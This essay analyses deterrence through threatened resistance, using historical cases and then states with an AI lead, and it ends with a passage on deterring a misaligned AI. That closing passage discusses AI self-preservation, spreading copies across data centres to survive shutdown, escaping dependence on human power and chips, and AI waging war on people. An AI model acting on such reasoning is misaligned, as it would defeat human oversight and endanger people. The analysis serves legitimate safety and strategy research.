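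On one account, Russia's leaders did not expect Ukrainians to resist for long when Russia invaded in 2022, despite public evidence that many would resist. In a December 2021 poll by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology, about a third of Ukrainians said they would take up arms against a Russian invasion, and about a fifth said they would resist in other ways. But Russia had seized Crimea in 2014 with almost no shooting, which may have influenced Putin more than a poll could. Ukraine's law on national resistance, meant to organise citizens to resist, had also come into force less than eight weeks before the invasion.

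Mearsheimer disagrees. He thinks Putin saw Ukraine's ties with NATO as a threat to Russia's existence and pursued limited aims, hoping to force Ukraine to negotiate. Russia sent at most 190,000 troops, while Germany used 1.5 million to conquer the western half of Poland in 1939. Russia also proposed talks on the second day of the invasion and withdrew from around Kyiv when negotiations began in Istanbul.

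The small size of the force fits the usual account at least as well, since a government that expected Ukraine to collapse would have had little reason to send a large army. Russia also landed airborne troops at an airfield outside Kyiv on the first day, which makes more sense as an attempt to take the capital. If Mearsheimer is right, however, the invasion is stronger evidence against the argument that the prospect of long resistance deters. Putin would have attacked because he thought the stakes were too high to hold back, and clearer preparations for long resistance might not have stopped him.

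The war in Ukraine has now outlasted the First World War, mainly because Ukraine's army survived and Western countries supplied it. It shows how much damage long resistance by a state with an army can do to a stronger invader, but it provides little evidence about sabotage after a defeat.

### Switzerland in 1940

By the end of June 1940, Germany and Italy almost surrounded Switzerland, a country of about four million people. German staff officers drew up plans for an invasion, later known as Operation Tannenbaum, but Hitler never ordered it. On 25 July General Henri Guisan, the Swiss commander, told his officers that most of the army would withdraw to a fortified area in the Alps, the *réduit*. The army would leave the lowlands, where most Swiss people lived, to the invader, but it would hold the mountains and could destroy the railway tunnels linking Germany with Italy.

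Stephen Halbrook, an American lawyer who has written on the Second World War, credits Switzerland's preparations and large citizen army with keeping Germany out. But the German planners do not seem to have been very afraid. Captain Otto Wilhelm von Menges, who wrote an early plan, thought Switzerland might well give in to an ultimatum, and the high command later cut the proposed force from 21 divisions to 11.

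Other historians stress what Germany could get without invading. Swiss factories sold it arms and machinery, and the Swiss central bank bought more than a billion francs' worth of gold from it during the war. German coal also reached Italy through the Alpine tunnels. The Swiss historian Jakob Tanner argued that the *réduit* helped this trade, because sending soldiers home from the lowlands put them back to work in industries that supplied Germany. Hitler was also occupied with Britain and soon with the Soviet Union.

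These explanations are compatible, because Germany could have the trade and the tunnels in peacetime but risked losing both in a war. The threat to the tunnels was believable partly because carrying it out would have taken only a few hours. The small country might do better to mine the port its neighbour wants in advance than to threaten decades of ambushes, although this would also put its own people out of work.

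### Finland after 1944

The Soviet Union tried to subdue Finland in the winter of 1939–40 and lost more than 120,000 soldiers against a country of under four million. It attacked again in the summer of 1944, but the Finnish army stopped the offensive with German help. Finland then accepted an armistice that required it to give up territory, pay heavy reparations and allow a Soviet naval base near Helsinki. The Soviet Union did not occupy the rest of the country.

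In the autumn of 1944, Finnish officers secretly hid weapons around the country so that they could fight a guerrilla war if the Soviet Union occupied it. The authorities discovered the caches in 1945, and the courts later convicted nearly 1,500 people. Because the scheme was secret, it cannot have influenced Soviet leaders before they agreed to the armistice.

But they already knew how Finns fought. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister at the time, told the writer Felix Chuev decades later that annexing Finland would have left the Soviet Union with a festering wound, because the Finns were so stubborn. This is unusually direct evidence for the fifth premise, though Molotov may not be a reliable witness, since he was old and defending his record.

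Stalin gave a different reason for leaving Finland unoccupied. According to the Yugoslav communist Milovan Djilas, he agreed in early 1948 that this had been a mistake and said he had worried too much about the Americans. Historians also point out that the Red Army was needed for the advance on Berlin, and that Finland's post-war leaders worked hard to convince Moscow that their country would never again serve as a base for an attack on the Soviet Union. In 1948 they signed a treaty to that effect. Moscow could therefore get most of what it wanted without occupying Finland.

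The history of the Baltic states makes the fear of guerrillas look less decisive. Partisans there fought Soviet rule into the early 1950s, and about 20,000 of them died in Lithuania alone, but the Soviet Union kept all three countries. It evidently could tolerate a long insurgency when it wanted the territory enough, and no Baltic army had first inflicted heavy losses on its invading forces.

### Announced resistance today

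The Baltic and Nordic states now openly plan for total defence, in which civilians, companies and local authorities have tasks in a war. Sweden has sent every household a brochure that tells people to treat any report that resistance has ended as false. This instruction makes it harder for an invader to end the fighting by capturing the government and forcing it to surrender.

The *Resistance Operating Concept*, which the Swedish Defence University published with American special forces, defines resistance as an organised effort by the whole of society to restore independence after part or all of a country is occupied. The resistance therefore has a clear end point. The document recommends building the organisation in peacetime and under legal control, which should make it less alarming than scattered armed groups. A government has to publicise the network without revealing who belongs to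 it, and an adversary may well doubt the parts it cannot see.

Baltic leaders put little trust in resistance after an occupation. In June 2022 Kaja Kallas, then Estonia's prime minister, complained that NATO's existing plans would let her country be overrun and liberate it only after 180 days, when it would already have been wiped off the map. NATO then promised a stronger defence from the first day, and the Baltic states began to plan bunkers along their borders. Since they all belong to NATO, nobody can tell how much of any Russian restraint is due to their citizens' readiness to resist.

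Taiwan's debate is mostly about how to deny China a quick victory. Admiral Lee Hsi-min, a former head of Taiwan's armed forces, proposed spending less on large ships and aircraft and more on mines, mobile missiles and other weapons that could survive the first strikes. He also wanted a volunteer force to fight on in the towns and hills. His critics say that Taiwan needs ships and aircraft to respond to Chinese pressure in peacetime. Taiwan has since lengthened conscription from four months to a year, and its government told citizens in a 2025 handbook that any claim of surrender would be false.

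Lee's ideas are close to those of the Lebanese naval officer Paul Zgheib. In *Deterrence by Disruption* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), Zgheib argues that small maritime states should disrupt the sensors, communications and command systems an attacker relies on, because a strong state that cannot count on a quick victory has less reason to attack. The American analyst Michael Gerson likewise treats preventing a fait accompli, a quick seizure that is over before help can arrive, as central to deterrence without nuclear weapons.

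A guerrilla war on Taiwan would be hard to supply once China controlled the sea around the island. Mearsheimer also expects China to be hard to deter because it is so committed to ending the island's independence. Taiwan therefore has good reason to put most of its effort into stopping a landing and treat later resistance as a supplement.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iranian officials had threatened for decades to close the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran for twelve days, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel, but it attacked only one American base with missiles, in Qatar, and gave advance warning. Its parliament voted to close the strait, but the government left it open. An American president could easily have concluded that the larger threats were bluffs.

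On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and their opening strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had warned President Trump in several briefings that Iran might use mines, drones and missiles to block the Strait of Hormuz, according to Kurdistan24's *Trump Was Warned Iran Might Close Strait of Hormuz Before Ordering Strikes*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Trump replied that Iran would probably capitulate first, and that American forces could deal with a closure. Unnamed officials quoted in The Daily Beast's *Staggering Reason Trump Made Such a Mess of His War Exposed* said Trump was certain that Iranians would rise up and end the war within days.

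This closely resembles the neighbour's expectation that the small country will collapse before it can retaliate. Iran had prepared for that possibility with its "mosaic defense," formally adopted in 2005, which spread command among many units so that they could keep fighting after an attack had killed their leaders (Shuker and Milburn, *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed*, 2026). The doctrine was publicly known, but it did not change the belief in Washington that killing the leaders would end the war.

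Iran carried out its threat. Within two weeks, traffic through the strait had fallen by 97 percent, according to UN figures cited by Reuters and repeated in Inquisitr's *Trump Proceeded With Iran War Despite Hormuz Closure Risk, Report Says* (2026). Iran also fired thousands of missiles and drones at Gulf states. The bombing left Iran able to continue. Digi24's *„Primul lucru din manualul iranian”*, a Romanian summary of a New York Times report, says American officials estimated in April that Iran still had about 40 percent of its attack drones and over 60 percent of its missile launchers.

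After 38 days the two sides agreed to a ceasefire, hours before a deadline after which Trump had promised much heavier attacks. Mint's *Why Iran thinks it won the war despite huge military losses* quotes the analyst Alex Vatanka, who thought Iran had hurt the American economy enough to discourage Trump from trying again. In June the United States ended a naval blockade of Iran and allowed it to export oil, in return for an end to the fighting and the reopening of the strait. The deal soon collapsed. After new attacks on ships in July, American forces hit about 170 targets in two days, according to The National's *What has the US achieved with its latest strikes on Iran?* (2026).

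In early December Iran was still attacking tankers, and the United States was again blockading Iran's ports. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reports that oil cost over 30 percent more than before the war, though the White House said that the shipping lanes were open and exports had recovered. Iran was suffering too. The American military said in November that the blockade had stopped Iran from exporting more than $30 billion of crude oil.

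The prospect of lasting harm did not prevent the war, but it has probably affected how the United States and Israel have fought since April. Neither has resumed bombing on the scale of the first weeks. The Associated Press reported that Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, was close to ordering new attacks in the autumn but held off because the United States would not support them. His office denied this. Trump may simply prefer the blockade because it is less of a burden for him. Any deterrence Iran has gained is not secure, since Trump has also said that new Israeli strikes would "make sense," and according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump inclined to resume Iran strikes after New Year if no deal*, he was inclined to resume American strikes if talks failed.

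Iran's terms for stopping may be part of the problem. It has set seven conditions but has not published the full list. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *بزشكيان يريد «حلاً سلمياً»... و«الحرس» يلوح بتوسيع الهجمات* (2026), officials' statements suggest the conditions include an end to sanctions, compensation, and guarantees against further attacks. Trump could meet some of these in a day, but he could not easily prove that the United States will never attack again.

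Also unlike the small country, Iran has not been occupied. It kept its government, its coast and much of its arsenal. The United States and Israel never tried to conquer a country of some 90 million people, and the memory of Iraq may be one reason. If so, the prospect of guerrilla war deterred an invasion but did not prevent bombing.

### What separates the cases

Visible preparation helps, but leaders can disregard it. Ukraine prepared late, and Iraq's future insurgents had made no visible preparations. Finland had shown in battle how hard its people would fight, which is harder to dismiss than a law or a brochure. Iran's preparations were visible and Trump's advisers warned him about the strait, but he expected the war to end too soon for that to matter. A small country therefore has to convince its neighbour that it will not collapse in the first week, perhaps by showing that its units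 can act without orders from the capital.

The attacker's stakes seem to matter more than the prospect of long resistance. Germany and the Soviet Union could get much of what they wanted from Switzerland and Finland without occupying them. Russia in 2022 thought it could not get what it wanted from Ukraine by other means, and China may come to think the same about Taiwan. The small country might be more likely to keep its port by letting the neighbour's ships use it on good terms than by training more saboteurs.

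Outside support deters only if the attacker expects it. Western weapons helped keep Ukraine in the war, but the largest deliveries came after Russia attacked. By his own account, Stalin held back in Finland because he was worried about the Americans, though he later decided they would have done nothing.

The successes were also due in large part to denial. Switzerland could have wrecked the tunnels an invader wanted, and Finland had an army that had just stopped a Soviet offensive. Iran's threat to shipping was much closer to pure punishment, and it failed to prevent the attack. None of these cases clearly shows a state that expected an easy military victory and held back only because it feared sabotage afterwards. Molotov's remark about Finland comes closest, but he had no reason to expect an easy victory there.

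## When the stronger side is a state with a large lead in AI

So far the neighbour has been stronger than the small country mainly because it is larger. Its guards and engineers have improved over the years, but slowly enough for saboteurs to see the change and adapt. A neighbour with a large lead in AI might improve much faster, and in ways the small country could not copy.

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most able people. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that AGI could be transformative. They quote a forecast of a century's technological progress in a decade. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement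 and production before they change anything.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) takes the term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who meant enough superiority to achieve complete world domination. The definition in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) also requires that the holder can keep its position indefinitely.

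The neighbour could always beat the small country's army, but it could not escape the harm afterwards. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could escape it by definition, because a state does not dominate a rival that can still hurt it badly enough to change its decisions. The dispute is over whether a lead in AI would bring such an advantage.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" can subdue its adversaries but must still fear their nuclear weapons, while a state with a "strategic monopoly" need not fear them. The small country has only saboteurs, so subnuclear dominance would be enough to defeat its threat.

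### A weaker side without nuclear weapons

A neighbour that could watch everyone would quickly find the saboteurs, which on the earlier figures cut the present value of its losses from 71 to 19. If AI also made guarding the port 50 percent cheaper each year, the losses would come to 10 / (0.04 + 0.5 + 0.5), or just under 10 (own arithmetic). The neighbour could then almost ignore the threat of indefinite sabotage, because the present value of all its losses would be less than the loss from a single year of sabotage at full strength.

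AI might also give weaker sides new ways to do harm. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon worries less about wars between great powers than about individuals and small groups gaining access to weapons of mass destruction or learning to spread distrust more effectively.

That would support the argument's first premise, since an occupied people would keep more power to hurt. But it would weaken the fourth premise. If anyone with a grievance can do great harm, the small country's government can't promise the neighbour that it will be safe if it holds back, and the neighbour has more reason to control or destroy the whole population.

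### Whether AI could make a nuclear force useless

A rival with nuclear weapons can threaten far more, but Pimpale argues that it may still be less safe than it looks. To disarm it, an attacker has to destroy nearly all its weapons at once and stop any that survive. He thinks this has always been physically possible but too expensive, and he illustrates the point with hypothetical prices. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the side building interceptors loses the arms race. If a leader in AI could build the interceptor for $100,000 while the missile's price stayed the same, the rival would lose it instead.

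Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten, even without better robots. He reasons from what makes aerospace products expensive. At two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of spending and administration another 21 or 22 percent. Most of that money pays for mental work, which AI might do. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

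A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile, whereas in his example the interceptor becomes a hundred times cheaper. Even a tenfold cut would be hard to achieve. If research, development and administration cost the two companies nothing, they would still spend 31 to 51 percent of what they do now, a reduction by a factor of only two or three. To reach a factor of ten, AI would also have to remove 68 to 80 percent of what they spend on production and launches (own arithmetic). It might remove a good part of this, because production also involves engineers' time and components priced like the star tracker.

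The starting ratio of defence costs to missile costs matters too. CBO's figures for the space layer of the American missile shield implied spending over $700 on defence for each dollar the attacker spent on missiles, and a hundredfold fall would still leave the defender spending over $7 (own arithmetic). But a much richer state could afford to spend seven times as much as its rival, or the same amount, more easily than the rival could afford to keep building missiles.

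Fearon expects nuclear powers to remain vulnerable to one another. A leader in AI would need either a strike that disarmed its rival or a nearly perfect defence to escape that vulnerability. A rival that saw this coming could use decoys, make its movements random, cut its command systems off from outside networks, and deliver a bomb by means other than a missile. Much of this would not require advanced AI.

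He also thinks that greater intelligence does not remove some kinds of uncertainty. No adviser, however clever, can predict the result of a general's private coin toss. A disarming strike depends on thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse together, so neither people nor machines would have real data to estimate its chance of success from.

Fearon argues that even an enormous economic lead gives a country little power over a nuclear state. He compares war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which size and strength count, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A poor state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a rich one. North Korea is his main example.

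Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, reach a similar conclusion. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy said that an attacker would need to be close to 100 percent certain of success without being able to test its plan. Lalwani imagined the US president being told that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons. To act on that claim, the president would have to trust it enough to risk the destruction of American cities if it was wrong.

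### Where they disagree

The disagreement is partly about how long countermeasures would work. Pimpale agrees that a threatened state can build more launchers and keep its forces on higher alert, but he expects this to work only in the short term. A state without advanced AI might pay more for each new silo than the leading state pays to defeat it. Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out that many ways of hiding weapons are cheap and need little technology, so a state can fall far behind in AI and still keep its weapons safe.

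They accept that dangerous periods could arise if AI advanced faster than rivals adapted. Rivals could see a leader filling space with interceptors and would have time to respond, but they may get no warning if the leader suddenly becomes much better at interpreting the intelligence it already collects.

An attack can also be less complete if the leader combines it with a missile defence. Suppose a rival has 100 nuclear weapons and an attack has a separate 99 percent chance of destroying each. The chance that it destroys them all is only 37 percent. If a missile defence has a separate 90 percent chance of stopping each surviving weapon, the chance that nothing gets through rises to 90 percent. Against a force of 20 weapons, the chance is 82 percent without the defence and 98 percent with it (own arithmetic).

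These calculations explain why Pimpale treats finding weapons and intercepting them as parts of one programme. They also suggest that a large lead in AI would threaten small nuclear forces well before large ones. But they assume failures are independent, and Fearon's objection is strongest when failures are linked, since a single kind of decoy that fools every sensor could save dozens of weapons.

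Strategists also disagree about how much damage an attacker would accept. Winter-Levy describes a common view among academics that destroying 90 percent of a large arsenal achieves little, because the rest would still devastate the attacker. The opposing view, which has long guided American policy, is that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If American leaders act on this second view, AI could make their threats more believable even if it doesn't enable a strike that destroys the whole arsenal.

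Fearon's argument is more convincing than Pimpale's for large, well-protected arsenals whose owners have years to respond. Pimpale's is stronger for a small force whose owner is slow to notice the danger. Much depends on how quickly AI advances, which neither can predict.

A state may take dangerous steps before anyone knows who is right. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) suggests that a nuclear power that feared being disarmed might give more people the authority to launch, or install systems that launch automatically. Both steps would make retaliation more certain but accidental war more likely. Rendall and colleagues add that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis.

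Even if nuclear deterrence survives, it protects only what a state might plausibly risk nuclear war to keep. Goldstein and Salib expect that a leader in AI could win wars in third countries without attacking its nuclear rivals' territory. The small country could then lose its port even if it had a nuclear-armed ally.

### How confidence changes the decision

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a formula for how large a prize would justify a disarming strike. Let π be the chance that the strike removes every means of retaliation, *V* the value of success, *D* the loss from retaliation if the strike fails, and *I* the cost of making the strike. Holding back brings neither gain nor loss. The attacker is indifferent when

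π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* = 0

which means that it strikes only if the prize is worth more than

*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

The table gives this threshold for a strike that costs 10 (own arithmetic, with invented figures).

| Chance that the strike disarms the rival | Threshold if retaliation costs 1,000 | Threshold if retaliation costs 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,020 | 2,020 |
| 80% | 263 | 513 |
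| 95% | 63 | 116 |
| 99% | 20 | 30 |

When an attack has even odds of success, almost no prize is worth the risk, but at 99 percent a prize worth 21 is enough. An attacker that values its prize at 100 strikes once it is about 92 percent sure of success, so AI could end deterrence without making the attacker certain.

The weaker side can respond by threatening more harm or by creating more doubt. If its adversary is 99 percent confident, doubling the harm raises the threshold only from 20 to 30. Lowering the adversary's confidence to 95 percent raises the threshold to 63. A state that faces a leader in AI may therefore gain more from decoys than from larger bombs.

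What matters is the leader's own estimate of the chance of success, which may differ from an AI system's. Suppose the system estimates a 99 percent chance, but the president sees a one-in-five chance that the enemy has deceived the system, in which case the strike would have only a 50 percent chance of working. The president's overall confidence is then 89 percent, and the threshold is 132 instead of 20 (own arithmetic). Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument depends on leaders having such doubts. A president who had watched the system make hundreds of correct predictions might have fewer doubts, although none of those predictions would have tested the system against a whole nuclear arsenal.

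Tan's formula also assumes that waiting is safe. If the attacker expects to lose 50 by holding back, perhaps because the rival may strike first, the threshold at 95 percent confidence falls from 63 to about 11 (own arithmetic). A threatened state that puts its missiles on a hair trigger could therefore undermine its own deterrent, because it gives the other side more to fear from waiting even as it makes retaliation more certain.

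### Fast growth and the weight of later years

A threat of endless harm depends on how much the stronger side cares about later years, and rapid growth would probably make it care less. Economists often relate the real interest rate to growth by

*r* = ρ + θ*g*

where *g* is the yearly growth of consumption per person, ρ is people's impatience, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as they get richer. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more interest.

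The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* that long-term real interest rates would rise if people expected transformative AI soon. Rates would also rise if people expected AI to kill everyone, because nobody would live to spend their savings.

Suppose impatience is 1 percent a year and θ is 1. With growth of 3 percent, the interest rate is 4 percent, the rate used for the patient neighbour in earlier examples. With growth of 30 percent, it is 31 percent. At that higher rate, the losses from sabotage that costs the neighbour 10 a year for ever have a present value of 32 instead of 250, and a port that yields 3 a year for ever is worth about 10 instead of 75 (own arithmetic). Higher interest rates shrink both the punishment and the gain from conquest, so they do not by themselves favour the attacker.

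The result depends on whether the port's income and the damage grow with the economy. If the port's income also grows by 30 percent a year, growth cancels nearly all of the discounting and the port is worth 300. Damage that stays at 10 a year still comes to only 32, so the neighbour attacks. If the damage grows just as fast, because a richer port has more to wreck, it comes to 1,000 and the threat deters the attack (own arithmetic). But the damage can grow only if guarding the port does not become cheaper, and a leader in AI would probably find ways to make it cheaper.

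Fast growth also greatly reduces the share of output that a defence of fixed cost takes up. If guarding against the small country's attacks takes 2 percent of the neighbour's output today, it will take about 1.5 percent after ten years of growth at 3 percent, but only 0.15 percent after ten years at 30 percent (own arithmetic). At the faster rate, the attacks would have to become almost fourteen times as expensive to stop over those ten years to keep the share at 2 percent.

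If the stronger state's economy grew by 30 percent a year for a decade, a threat of steady sabotage would deter it less, because much of the harm would come later and be heavily discounted. Nuclear retaliation does not have this weakness, because the harm comes at once. The size of the effect is uncertain, since no large economy has ever grown that fast for that long, and a government may not discount threats to its survival at the market rate.

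### Sabotage before the gap opens

If retaliation might become useless later, the weaker side could threaten to act while it still can. Hendrycks and colleagues call their version of this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, each great power would expect its rivals to sabotage any AI project that looked like a bid for a strategic monopoly, so none would make such a bid.

The possible responses escalate from spying and covert interference to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think great powers are already in this position, because AI projects are much easier to sabotage than to protect. They estimate that a large data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that total spending could reach several hundred billion dollars.

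MAIM deters mainly by denial, since it threatens to make the project fail. It also gives a state that is ahead a reason of its own to stop, and Tan's model shows why that could matter. Suppose AI deployed too early might cause a catastrophe for everyone. A state that holds back while its rival deploys suffers the same catastrophe, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect whether a state prefers to lead or follow. For example, suppose the winner takes everything, deployment has a 50 percent chance of being safe, and deploying lowers a state's payoff by 10. Each state then prefers to go first once the prize exceeds 20, whether the catastrophe would lower its payoff by 1,000 or a million (own arithmetic).

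Nuclear retaliation restrains an attacker because the attacker can avoid the harm by holding back, but a state in Tan's race cannot avoid the harm that way. This result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the first state does not. Tan cites Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who studied the choice before a race begins and found that states can restrain one another if the danger is greater than the advantage of going first.

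The threat behind MAIM needs a trigger that both sides can recognise. Karl Mueller, in the same volume as Fearon, expects outsiders to find it hard to monitor progress towards AGI precisely. A state could move towards a monopoly in small steps, like Schelling's child wading into the water, and no single training run might seem worth a war. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, and suggest that AI inspectors might one day check a data centre without revealing its secrets.

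Pimpale thinks sabotage can work only early, because a leader with a large enough advantage will already have trained the AI systems it needs. Sabotage may also only delay a project. If each attack set the project back by a year and had a 90 percent chance of working, the chance of ten successes in a row would be 35 percent (own arithmetic). A side that relied on sabotage alone would again have to keep attacking indefinitely.

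The leader can also threaten to retaliate for sabotage. Mueller thinks nuclear and conventional forces may do much to discourage large attacks on American AI facilities, and he says much the same of China. These forces would do less to discourage small or deniable attacks. A state that expects to stay hidden is hard to deter, and one that is losing the race may sacrifice some of its own AI industry to cripple its rival's. Covert sabotage is therefore the hardest kind to deter, but it is also a poor warning because the victim may mistake it for an ordinary fault.

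Another objection is that these risks may be unnecessary. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would still work against a state with a lead in AI, a state that fell behind could still protect its most important interests. Mueller adds that China might be content to follow closely and copy what works. A false belief that the leader was about to gain a monopoly could then cause a war over an advantage that would never have existed.

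MAIM is an arrangement among great powers and would do little for the small country. The small country might benefit if a great power stopped the neighbour's AI project, but it could not count on that power caring about the port.

### Whether the leader could promise restraint

The leading state could try to remove the reason for sabotage by promising not to use its advantage to threaten other states' survival. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might make such a promise believable. They think this would be very hard if rivals were certain that the United States was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, because it would soon be so powerful that rivals could predict little from its past conduct or the penalties it now faces for breaking its word.

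They call this the power shift problem. Growth makes it worse, because sums that look large today may soon be trivial. A leading state might promise to forfeit $100 billion if it broke its word. That is about 0.3 percent of America's present output, but after ten years of growth at 30 percent it would be about 0.02 percent (own arithmetic). A pledge of a fixed share of output would hold its value better as the economy grew, provided someone could collect it.

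Patell and Guest also describe a type shift problem, in which the people who make a promise may leave office or come to want more once they have the power to take it. Rivals may believe the current president is sincere and still fear the next one.

A state can commit itself to a promise by ensuring that it would suffer for breaking it. Public pledges do this if voters or allies would punish a leader for going back on them. But voters might not object to a broken promise that made their country stronger, and other countries could do little to punish a state that dominated them. Patell and Guest therefore also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would make it difficult or impossible for the leading state to threaten other states' survival. Some of the more promising mechanisms depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

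Sharing the benefits would make losing the race less frightening. Tan proposes that the winner hand over part of its gains, for instance under a windfall clause, a promise made in advance to share exceptionally large profits. In the earlier example, a state preferred to go first once the prize exceeded 20. Giving the loser a quarter of the prize would raise that threshold to 40, and a 40 percent share would raise it to 100. If a catastrophe meant a loss of 1,000, the loser's share would have to be about 49.5 percent to remove the temptation to deploy at an expected loss (own arithmetic). A leader is unlikely to give away almost half of what it wins, and the rival would have to trust the leader to pay after becoming much stronger.

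Pimpale doubts that a leading state would agree to limits, because arms control has worked only when it required similar sacrifices from both sides. Patell and Guest reply that the leading state would also benefit from limits, since a war to stop its AI programme could do it extreme damage even if it won. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

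A leader's promises of restraint can prevent a preventive war more easily if rivals are unsure what AI will bring. Suppose a rival would lose 1,000 units of value if the leader destroyed its independence, and 200 if it fought a preventive war that removed the danger. It attacks if it puts the chance of losing its independence above 20 percent. Suppose it sees a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60 percent chance that the leader gets one if so, and an 80 percent chance that the leader would then use it to destroy the rival's independence. The overall chance is 24 percent, so the rival attacks. If the leader's promises reduce the last figure to 50 percent, the overall chance falls to 15 percent and the rival holds back, although it still thinks the promises are as likely to be broken as kept (own arithmetic).

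Patell and Guest point out that a rival may expect to catch up with the leader, or to gain some other advantage, so it needs to trust the leader's promise only until then. The small country has no prospect of catching up with its neighbour, so it would need a promise that lasted much longer.

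## When the stronger side is an AI system

A state with a large lead in AI still has cities to lose and a president who may doubt what its machines report, but an AI system acting on its own aims might have neither. Researchers call a system misaligned when its aims conflict with those of the people it is supposed to serve. Suppose a misaligned system, much more capable than any government, aims to take the port for its power station. The small country's people could again promise to resist for as long as any of them survived. No such conflict has happened, so the evidence consists of arguments, models and simulations.

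### What people could hold at risk

To deter an adversary, the other side must be able to damage something the adversary values. An AI system might not fear being switched off, but it would probably have reason to avoid it. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to protect and improve themselves unless their designers counteracted this. A system can't pursue its aims, whatever they are, once it is switched off, so threatening to switch it off threatens those aims.

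The threat is weaker if the AI system runs as many copies. Suppose it has one copy in each of ten data centres, and people have an independent 90 percent chance of shutting down each copy. The chance that at least one survives is 65 percent, and with 50 data centres it is 99.5 percent (own arithmetic). If the system cares only that its aims are achieved, no matter by whom, then losing nine copies out of ten means losing time and computing power but little else. The threat would be stronger if each copy valued its own survival, but people may not know which kind of system they face.

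The supply of electricity and chips is a better target, because cutting it would hurt every copy at once. People run the power stations and chip factories today, but a capable system would try to stop depending on them. Suppose an embargo would make the system lose 10 units in the first year, and building its own power plants and factories would halve that loss each year. Even if the system did not discount the future, its total loss from an endless embargo would be only 20 units, equal to two years of embargo at full strength (own arithmetic). The embargo would also hurt people, because hospitals and banks need electricity and chips too.

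People could instead threaten to wreck what the system wants, for example by planting explosives in the power station. They can do this only if they know what it wants. They can usually guess what a government values, because governments consist of people, but an AI system might value something nobody has thought of or nobody can reach. It may also have no territory where saboteurs could attack it.

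### Whether it would believe the threat and the promise

The threat can deter the system only if it expects people to carry it out. The system might judge this better than a foreign government could, because it could study a large record of what people have done after defeats, including how many went back to work. It might also doubt that every government and company would join an embargo while some were profiting from its services. Or it might follow a policy of ignoring threats.

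People would find it hard to tell what the system believed, and they would not know how patient it was. A patient system would not necessarily be easier to deter, because it would give more weight to a gain that outlasts the punishment.

The hardest part may be assuring the system that people will leave it alone if it does not attack. Companies regularly retire AI models when better ones are ready, and they retrain models whose behaviour they dislike. A system that expected people to replace it or change its aims however well it behaved would have little to lose by attacking. One government could promise to leave it alone, but other governments and later ones might not keep the promise. If the system believed that people would resist for ever, it might also decide that removing them was easier than enduring their resistance, especially once it no longer needed their labour.

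### Goldstein's argument

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) uses a bargaining model of war to ask whether people and AI systems could settle their conflicts peacefully. He considers systems that are roughly as powerful as humanity, can anticipate how people will respond, and have aims that conflict with people's. He expects this conflict partly because developers shape a system's aims only indirectly, through training, and may reward the wrong thing. Another reason is that nearly any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and independence, which people will not want to give up.

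AI systems could fight without a government of their own. Goldstein suggests that they might wage a civil war, perhaps as guerrillas inside a human state. In that case they would be the side threatening endless sabotage.

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should be some bargain that both prefer to war. Suppose two sides are dividing resources worth 100, war would destroy 20, and the winner would take the rest. If each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect 40 from war, so both do better with any division that gives each more than 40. If the AI system has a 95 percent chance, it can expect 76 and people only 4. A bargain is still possible, but it would leave people with between 4 and 24 (own arithmetic).

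This assumes the two sides agree about who would win. If war leaves the winner 80 of the original 100, an AI system that puts its own chance at 70 percent expects 56 from fighting, and people who put theirs at 60 percent expect 48. These add up to 104, so no division of 100 can give both sides as much as they expect (own arithmetic). Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between people and AI systems, because an AI system's test scores do not translate into chances of victory, nobody has fought such a war before, and biological weapons might do nothing to a machine.

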